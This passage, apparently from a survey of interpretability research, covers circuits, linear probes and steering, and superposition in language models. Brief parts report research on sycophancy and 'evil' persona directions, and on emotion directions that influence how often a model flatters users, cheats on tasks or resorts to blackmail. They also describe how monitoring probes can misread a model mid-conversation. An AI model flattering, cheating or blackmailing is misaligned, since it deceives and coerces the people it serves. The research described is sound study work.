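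The average also hid large differences between prompts. Two prompts that score 150% and 24% average 87%, though the circuit describes neither well. In Miller and colleagues' tests, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

Miller and colleagues argued that some of this sensitivity arises because the circuit's task isn't clearly defined. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to choose which name. Setting activations to zero destroys that information, so the circuit must also work out that a name is needed. They tested the idea on tiny transformers whose weights came from a known program. Automatic search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly when the search and the definition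 of the correct circuit used the same kind of replacement. The variation between individual sentences is a more serious problem, because a circuit for one simple task fits some examples much better than others however the task is defined.

Wang and colleagues left open what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend and what the MLP blocks contribute, although the model cannot do the task without the later ones.

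### Training networks to be easier to read

Researchers can train a network to have tidier circuits instead of searching for a tidy circuit in an ordinary network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, setting most of the weights to zero after every training step and keeping only the largest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

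The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they deleted as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model with the same overall loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

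Gao and colleagues drew the whole circuit for closing strings, with its 12 nodes and 9 connections, in one diagram. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

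A circuit for counting brackets allowed a stronger test. The model has to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two brackets. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did in both the circuit and the complete model. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

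Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a given size, making the weights sparser makes a model more interpretable but less capable. Larger models do better on both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. On more complex tasks, some nodes still served several functions.

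*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applied the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This suggests that ordinary networks are hard to read partly because of how training packs the computation into the weights. But it doesn't make the ordinary networks people use any easier to read. Gao and colleagues have begun to address this problem by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark.

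### When several circuits fit

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every sub-network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, there were on average 536 ways to assign logical operations to the neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activity.

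The researchers also started from known algorithms and looked for them in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", for example, or as "A without B, or B without A". They tried two algorithms, and both passed a strict intervention test, in 159 different placements in the network. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

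Méloux and colleagues considered several replies. One is that an explanation only needs to predict and control behaviour, so it doesn't have to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Another reply is to require more of an explanation, for instance that it account for the parts of the network it leaves out. This would probably rule out many of the 85 circuits, since a sub-network that can perform the task alone may not be the one the full network relies on. It is less clear that a stricter requirement would decide between algorithms that have already passed an intervention test.

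XOR is also an extreme case, because it has only four inputs and many explanations can fit so little behaviour. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling significantly beyond four operations. Modular addition with a modulus of 113 has thousands of inputs, and Nanda and colleagues' algorithm had to fit the network's weights as well as its answers.

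In language models, circuits that look different may do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, which is what induction heads do, and the researchers varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections. But connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers that had been trained to use two separate rules. The researchers concluded that search methods find one of many interchangeable descriptions of a single mechanism.

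Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found similar redundancy among neurons. He used two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asked only for the first step (here, the name of the film's main character). In three models with one to two billion parameters, this made the model favour the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, so these subsets may be parts of one mechanism spread over many neurons rather than separate mechanisms.

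Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that ablation can be misleading. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the same 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing. The model depended on their steady output, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

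### From small networks to large ones

Small networks can disprove the claim that training always produces something nobody can understand, and they let researchers test their methods against a known answer. They cannot show how much of a large model works in the same way, and the choice of tasks makes them a favourable sample. Modular addition, for example, has a short rule that replaces a table of 12,769 answers, but no such rule replaces the particular facts Lillicrap and Kording had in mind, such as what balloons are made of.

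Some findings from small networks carry over to larger ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off the induction heads in language models that were learning to predict artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it was also contributing.

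The name circuit generalised less well. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, and again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer. But some of these heads did not attend to either name, which suggested more complicated behaviour.

The right level of detail is also harder to find in language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits varied little across examples of the same task, but circuits for unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, so they revealed little about any one task. The neuron circuits differed between tasks but also changed from example to example.

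Labour is another limit. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyse one operation in a one-layer network, and said that larger models would require automated methods. Newer tools such as attribution graphs, which trace how a large model produces a single response, automate part of the work but leave some of the computation unexplained. Gao and colleagues expect that even if their method scales, circuits for complex behaviour will be too large for people to understand without automated help. They also allow that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

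## Concepts stored as directions: evidence from probing and steering

Even when nobody can follow a large model's whole computation, researchers can ask what its activations represent at a given point. Most of them start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. As *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains, this would let researchers both detect and change a concept with simple arithmetic:

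strength = h · v
h′ = h + cv

Here h is the activation, v is the concept's direction, with a length of 1, and c is how far the researcher moves h along v. The concept's strength is the dot product h · v, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (3, 4), the strength is 5. Adding 2v (c = 2) changes h to (4.2, 5.6) and raises the strength to 7. The strength of a concept whose direction is at right angles to v, such as (0.8, −0.6), stays at 0.

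This arithmetic would work for any list of numbers. Under the hypothesis, v also stands for the same concept in every context, and adding it makes the model behave as if that concept had become stronger. Researchers test the first part with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from activations, and the second with steering, adding the direction while the model runs.

### From word vectors to a theory

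The idea is older than current language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its prominence to 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues studied the lists of numbers a network had learned for words. They found that subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting the list for "woman" from the list for "man". The pattern did not hold consistently. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

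*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies three things researchers meant by a linear representation. Some meant that word pairs such as king and queen all differ along the same direction. Others meant that a linear probe can measure the concept, and still others that adding a vector can change it without changing other concepts. The paper proves how the three are connected at a model's output.

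To choose the next word, a language model takes the dot product of its final state, λ, with a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary. The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is therefore λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). If all male–female pairs differ along one direction, that direction is a ready-made probe, because its dot product with λ gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair.

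For steering, Park and colleagues used a second direction that has a positive dot product with the gender direction and a dot product of zero with the direction of any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as English versus French. Adding it to λ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" but does not change the odds of "king" against its French equivalent, "roi".

The probing and steering directions generally differ, because training constrains only the dot products between states and word vectors. Stretching the space of word vectors and compressing the space of states to match would leave every prediction unchanged, so angles within either space have no fixed meaning. Park and colleagues proposed measuring angles so that independent concepts are always at right angles, and proved that the probing and steering directions then coincide.

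They reported such directions for various concepts in Meta's Llama 2 models. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, found the same right angles practically everywhere, including where the theory says they should not occur. Almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this part of the evidence is weak. The proofs also apply only to the last layer, where the state is multiplied by the word vectors, so claims about earlier layers depend on experiments.

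In the strong version of the hypothesis, a network represents all its features as directions, so one clear exception would refute it. The weak version covers only some features, and Lee and colleagues complain that almost nothing could count against it. They want every claim to specify the model, the layer, the concept and the test data.

### A board game inside a network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs caught in a row between two of the player's own. The model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, each given only as a list of squares, with no description of the rules or the board.

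After training, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time, which shows that the model had not simply memorised games.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square from the activations as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% to 29% error rate on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer, though it too did badly on an untrained network. Li and colleagues also adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and the model's predictions shifted to moves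 that were legal on the altered board. They concluded that the model represented the state of the board, but not in a simple linear form.

A nonlinear probe is harder to interpret, because it may compute the answer itself. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* gives the extreme case of a probe so powerful that it extracts the list of moves from the activations and works out the board from those moves.

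Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong concepts. When they labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, compared with only 75% for linear probes trained on black and white.

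To convert "mine" into a colour, a probe also needs information about whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. This is the same kind of problem as XOR, which a small nonlinear network can solve but a linear probe can't. The "mine" and "yours" labels also suit the game because the rule for a legal move, stated in those terms, is the same for both players.

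The simpler description also made the model easier to edit. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues just added the "mine" direction for that square at each layer. Measured against the legal moves on the edited board, the model's predictions then had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 using Li and colleagues' more complicated method and 2.72 with no edit to the model.

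The model's internal representation of the board explains only part of how it plays. In the second half of a game, the model often identified the legal moves correctly before the layer where the full board became readable. Editing the board representation still changed its predictions at this stage of the game, so the model probably combines the board with some shortcut for positions with few empty squares.

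The Othello-GPT result is old and comes from a tiny model in a world whose state the researchers could calculate exactly. It is still one of the best-tested cases, because the same directions worked for both reading and editing. For a while the network appeared to be a counterexample to the linear hypothesis, which is a reason to be cautious about negative results.

### Maps and dates in language models

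Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for similar structure in models trained on ordinary text. They ran nearly 40,000 place names from around the world through Llama 2 models, saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City. For time, they trained probes to predict the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of newspaper headlines.

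The table gives the share of variation in location or date that each probe explained on new names, for the largest model (70 billion parameters).

| Names | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
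| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probes did hardly any better, so the information was already in linear form. The result for New York was poor, probably because many of its places are obscure.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw a problem with concluding that the model contains a map. The model might only have a separate direction for each country. A probe could then learn to give the France direction the latitude of France, the Japan direction the latitude of Japan, and so on. The probe would place every city near the middle of its country, using locations it had learned itself rather than a map in the model.

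To check whether the model itself represents location, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and tested them on places there. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 0. The average was 0.071 when training included the country and 0.164 when it didn't. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other places, but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model represents location, and noted that features for regions that cross national borders could produce the same result.

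### What a probe can show

Probes have two well-known weaknesses, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check for each. The first weakness is memorisation: a probe that seems to detect nouns may only have learned which words in its training data are nouns. To test for this, researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If the new probe does nearly as well as the original, the original's accuracy is weak evidence of how the model represents nouns.

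The second weakness is that a model may not use the information a probe finds. For example, a model could carry information about the length of a word that doesn't affect its output. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested for this by finding the direction a probe relies on, removing it from the activations and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became.

Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted, which is direct evidence that the model uses that representation. The evidence that language models use their internal maps of places and dates is less direct. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons whose weights line up with the probes' directions and whose activity follows the location or date of whatever the text names. This suggests that the model reads from those directions or writes to them. Gurnee and Tegmark said they had "barely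 scratched the surface" of how the model uses the maps.

A probe also needs labels, so it can find only concepts that a researcher has already thought of. Finding latitude with a probe is evidence against the prediction that networks contain no nameable units, but it doesn't show how much of the network humans could name, because a model full of concepts that humans don't have could also represent latitude.

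Some of the linearity may come from the training procedure. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows that, in a simplified mathematical model of language, predicting the next token and adjusting weights by gradient descent together push concepts towards linear representations. If so, finding a direction for gender would be weaker evidence than it seems of how well a network understands gender. But researchers would also have some reason to expect directions in future models, which is good for legibility, because developers still train language models to predict the next token. Like Park and colleagues' proofs, though, this argument applies only to the last layer.

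### Character traits and emotions

More recent studies look for broader concepts and test them by steering. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method for finding the direction of a character trait. Given the trait's name and description, a program generates prompts that draw out the trait and prompts that draw out its opposite, then subtracts the model's average activations on the second set from those on the first. The researchers tried this on two open models with seven and eight billion parameters, mainly for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts).

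Adding the evil direction made the models talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy direction made them flatter the user. Activity along the evil direction rose before the model began an evil reply. The researchers could also predict which data would give a model a trait by measuring how strongly the training examples activated that trait's direction. They caught some examples that an AI judge had missed, such as requests for romantic role-play, which activated the sycophancy direction.

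When training had already given a model a bad trait, the researchers could reduce the trait by subtracting its direction, but this also made the model less capable. So the direction wasn't as separate from everything else in the model as the ideal version of the hypothesis requires. Adding the direction during training worked better. This already produced the shift that the bad data would otherwise have trained into the model, so training had to change the weights less, and the model lost little or no general ability.

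In the strongest study of this kind in 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model and then one of the leading ones. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each emotion and averaged its activations over those stories. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions from each emotion's average, and removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

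The resulting directions responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user mentioned taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain. The emotion directions responded when the researchers changed only the number of milligrams, from a safe dose to a dangerous one.

They then tested whether the directions affect what the model says it prefers. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between every pair. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, like those used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74).

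Next, the researchers added a direction while the model was reading half of the activities, and repeated the comparisons. The blissful direction raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the hostile direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time with the blissful direction and 15% with the hostile one.

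Across the 35 directions tested, the size of the effect closely followed each direction's original correlation with the scores (r = 0.85). This is better evidence than a single successful example of steering, because measurements on the unaltered model predicted the results of the interventions. But many emotions are simply pleasant or unpleasant, so the 35 results may partly repeat one test of whether a direction is positive or negative.

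Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the emotion directions influence how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks and resorts to blackmail. They stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything. The directions represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including the emotions of other people in the conversation, rather than a lasting mood.

### When a direction changes its meaning

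A fixed direction is useful for monitoring only if its meaning stays the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether it does, mainly using the company's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They trained a linear probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, then tested the probe at different points in longer conversations.

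In the first test, a user said that it was "opposite day" and asked the model to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. After a few exchanges, the probe scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The probe might have learned to detect whichever answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. So Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe with opposite-day examples included, so that its direction would have to track the truth even when the expected answer was false.

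The new probe also failed in some conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The probe classified answers to basic science questions correctly throughout, but it began scoring false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones. The chakra conversation is stronger evidence of this failure, because nobody can be sure of the right answer to a question about a model's consciousness.

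Replaying a script written by a different model had a similar effect, whereas a passage clearly labelled as science fiction had a much weaker one. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the conversation leads the model to play a role and that its representations change to fit that role. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

One explanation is that the direction does represent factuality and the model comes to treat different statements as factual. Another is that it always represented something like "what this speaker would assert", which would give the same results as factuality on the usual test questions. Under either explanation, a reading of "factual" would not guarantee that a statement is true. Researchers can mislabel a direction even after showing that it affects behaviour.

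### Circles and other curves

The strong version of the hypothesis is false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including a study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who found that the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months in another. Other researchers found that several models place the numbers they are adding along a spiral, and that a type of recurrent network stores a token's position in nested shells.

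A circle suits the days of the week because Sunday comes just before Monday, whereas a straight line from Monday to Sunday would put those two furthest apart. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the days are evenly spaced around the circle, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). If a researcher then steers in a straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation at the halfway point is (0.05, 0.22), which is deep inside the circle and far from every day.

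Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested what happens to a model on such a path. Several of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the probabilities the model gave to each day. Both curves were loops with the days in order. The second is a loop because the model puts most of the probability on the right day and most of the rest on the days next to it.

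The researchers then moved the activations from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. The model's answer passed through the days in between when the activations followed the curve. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and in some tasks, unrelated words became more likely near the midpoint than any of the proper answers.

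The table shows two measures for four tasks. The first is the correlation between distances between activations and distances between the model's outputs. The second is how far steering pushed the outputs from those the model normally gives, so lower is better.

| Task | Match, along the curve | Match, straight line | Departure, along the curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
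| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The fitted curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so steering along it from Monday to Thursday was likely to produce those answers on the way. The reverse test is more convincing. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a natural sequence of outputs and used a program to search for activations that would produce it. Those activations followed the curve more closely than a straight line did in all four tasks, though the match was weakest for ages.

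Straight-line steering can also distort a concept in ways that are easy to miss. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how a language model represents its estimate of a bell-shaped distribution of numbers. Steering the estimated centre in a straight line from 300 towards 700 took it through 500, but made the estimated spread much too wide by that point. Steering along the curved path moved the centre while keeping the spread about the same.

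A curved representation can still be intelligible. A circle lies in a plane, so two linear measurements can locate a point on it, and the point's angle corresponds to the day. Adding days is a rotation, as it is in the small networks that learned modular addition. Someone who knows the shape can therefore name the states and see how a computation could use them.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines whether the next word fits on a line of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters written so far on the line as a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions. Attention heads twist this curve so that the model can compare the count with the line width and estimate how much room is left. The count is not stored along a single direction, but people can still follow the procedure.

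Goodfire reports other shapes that match known structure, including an arrangement of colours by hue, saturation and lightness, and the tree of life in models trained on genomes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, 2026) argues that researchers should treat such shapes, along with individual directions, as basic units of interpretability. A researcher who examines directions one at a time could find several that each respond to part of the week without noticing that the days form a circle.

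The shapes are harder to find when nobody knows what to look for. Wurgaft and colleagues drew their curves by grouping activations by answers they already knew. Bhalla's team is working on ways to find curves without such labels, but calls this "only half the battle", because researchers would still need to learn how the network computes with the shapes.

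## Superposition: how networks can store more features than they have dimensions

If a network represents concepts as directions, it can store more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little. This is called superposition. Without overlap, a space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions, all at right angles to one another, while a language model's vocabulary alone can contain 50,000 tokens. The overlap causes some interference, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

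The idea comes from research on word vectors. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues suggested that the vector for an ambiguous word is a sum of vectors for its meanings. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) recounts the example of "tie", whose vector combines one component close to words for clothing with another close to words for competition records. The best-known evidence that networks learn superposition is in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), for which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks small enough to check.

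### A network with a bottleneck

In a real network nobody knows the true list of features, so Elhage and colleagues made up their own. Each input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

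h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the compressed space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with each direction, giving one value per feature. WᵀW therefore contains the overlap between every pair of directions. The bias b shifts each value, and the ReLU then sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

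Without the ReLU, the best such a network can do is store m features at right angles and drop the rest. With the ReLU, it can store more than m. Suppose two features share a single dimension, one with the direction 1 and the other with −1. If only the first is active, at full strength, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. The same is true if only the second is active. But if both are active at full strength, they cancel and the network loses both.

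Whether sharing a dimension reduces the error depends on how often the two features are active together. Suppose they are equally important and each is active with probability p. If they share the dimension and the bias is zero, the average squared error is p²/3. If one feature gets the dimension and the network always guesses the other's average value, the error is p/3 − p²/4. When each feature is active 5% of the time, sharing produces about a nineteenth as much error. When both are always active, it produces four times as much. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and importance of features and saw trained networks switch abruptly between arrangements like these.

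### Five features in two dimensions

With five features and two dimensions, the result again depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

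Features A to E are arranged in order around the pentagon, and each direction has a length of 1. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap is cos 72°, or 0.31. Features that aren't neighbours are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. The table shows the readings before and after the network adds a bias of −0.31 and applies the ReLU.

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
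| A, before | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A, after | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B, before | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and B, after | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C, before | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| A and C, after | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A is active alone, the bias removes the false readings for its neighbours. It also lowers A's reading to 0.69, which the trained network corrects by making the directions longer. When two neighbours are active together, both register, but their readings are too high compared with that of a feature active alone. When A and C are active together, both read zero, and B, which lies between them, reads as active instead.

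No decoder could fix that last error, because adding the directions for A and C gives 0.62 times the direction for B. The two compressed numbers are therefore the same as if B alone had been active at 0.62. The error does little harm because it is rare. When each feature is active 10% of the time, about 8% of inputs have two or more active features, compared with 81% when each is active half the time.

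Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the features became sparser, the networks represented more of them, and groups of features formed regular shapes: opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers thought these shapes were probably at least partly a quirk of the toy model. In other experiments, features that tended to occur together pointed at right angles to each other where there was room, and features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions.

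### How many directions fit

Two dimensions have room for only a few nearly perpendicular directions, but the number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The dot product of two random unit vectors is a sum of many small positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. In d dimensions, the chance that its absolute value exceeds ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). N random vectors form about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that exceed ε is below one as long as N is less than exp(dε²/4).

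If we allow overlaps of up to 0.2, which keeps every pair of directions within 12 degrees of a right angle, this formula guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. Doubling the dimensions squares that number, so the formula guarantees about 485 million directions in 2,000 dimensions.

A network can't use all these directions at once, because interference adds up. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.01. If 50 features are active and all their overlaps with some inactive feature are positive, that feature gets a false reading of 0.5, which makes it hard to tell from an active one. If the signs are random, the overlaps mostly cancel and the false reading is about 0.07.

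Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved results of this kind for features that are either on or off. For suitable sets of directions, the toy model's formula can identify any set of up to about √d active features. If the active features are random, it succeeds with high probability for up to about d/log n of them, where n is the total number of features. Both limits omit constant factors.

Adding more features also tends to raise the number active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues calculated that if each feature is active on a fixed share of inputs, the number of features a network can recover grows only in proportion to its dimensions, not exponentially. This limit is still much higher for rarer features, rising nearly sevenfold by their formula when features are active 0.1% of the time instead of 1%.

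A network below the required size may leave some features out altogether. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 features, with 50 active at a time on average. Narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions but gave the rest almost no representation, even though all the features were equally common and important. Wider networks stored more, and beyond a critical width they stored all of them. That width grows roughly as k·log(n/k), where n is the total number of features and k is the average number active. When some features were more common than others, the networks stored the more common ones first. If real models behave like this, researchers will fail to find some rare concepts because the model doesn't represent them.

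### Computing in superposition

So far the toy network has only stored features and read them back, but a useful network must also compute new features from old ones. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. A ReLU neuron can handle only positive or only negative values, so the obvious method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), uses two neurons per feature and would cover only 20 of the 100.

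When features were active at least 30% of the time, each neuron represented one feature. At 1%, some neurons still represented a single feature, mostly the most important ones, while others represented many. At 0.1%, every neuron represented many features.

The researchers worked out part of how one such network operated. Some neurons handled two features unequally, for instance with input weights of 2 and −½ and output weights of ½ and 2. When the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, giving the correct output of 1 for the first feature but a false output of 4 for the second. When the second feature is −1, the activation is ½, giving the correct output of 1 for the second feature and a false output of only ¼ for the first. Another neuron strongly suppressed the second output whenever the first feature would have corrupted it. A person can therefore follow what these neurons do,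 even though they are polysemantic.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a single layer can detect every pair of features that are active together using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. The simple solution gives each pair its own neuron, which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. In their construction, each neuron instead receives a random subset of the features and activates when at least two of them are active. To check a particular pair, they average the outputs of all the neurons that receive both features. Other active features sometimes activate a few of these neurons by mistake, but if features are sparse, the average stays close to the right answer.

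For large enough numbers of features, this takes far fewer neurons than there are pairs, even if the inputs are in superposition. Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains the answers in readable form, which suggests that training would not have to find a precise arrangement of weights. But their proof does not show that the method saves neurons in networks of a realistic size. When the inputs are not in superposition, the number of neurons in the proof grows as the eighth power of log m, where m is the number of features. For 1,000 features that is about 5 million, ten times more than the simple solution needs, before counting constant factors.

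There is also an upper limit on how many features a layer can compute. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, considered networks that can be set up to compute any chosen list of pairs. A longer list takes more information to specify, and the network has to store that information in its weights. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. They also constructed networks that come close to this limit. The limit doesn't apply to Hänni and colleagues' network, because it computes every pair and the selection happens only when its output is read.

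A layer can therefore store exponentially more features than it can compute. This is fairly good news for legibility, because it suggests that a layer's number of weights limits how many features it computes. That limit could still be enormous in a large model, but it is far smaller than the number of directions available.

### Evidence from language models

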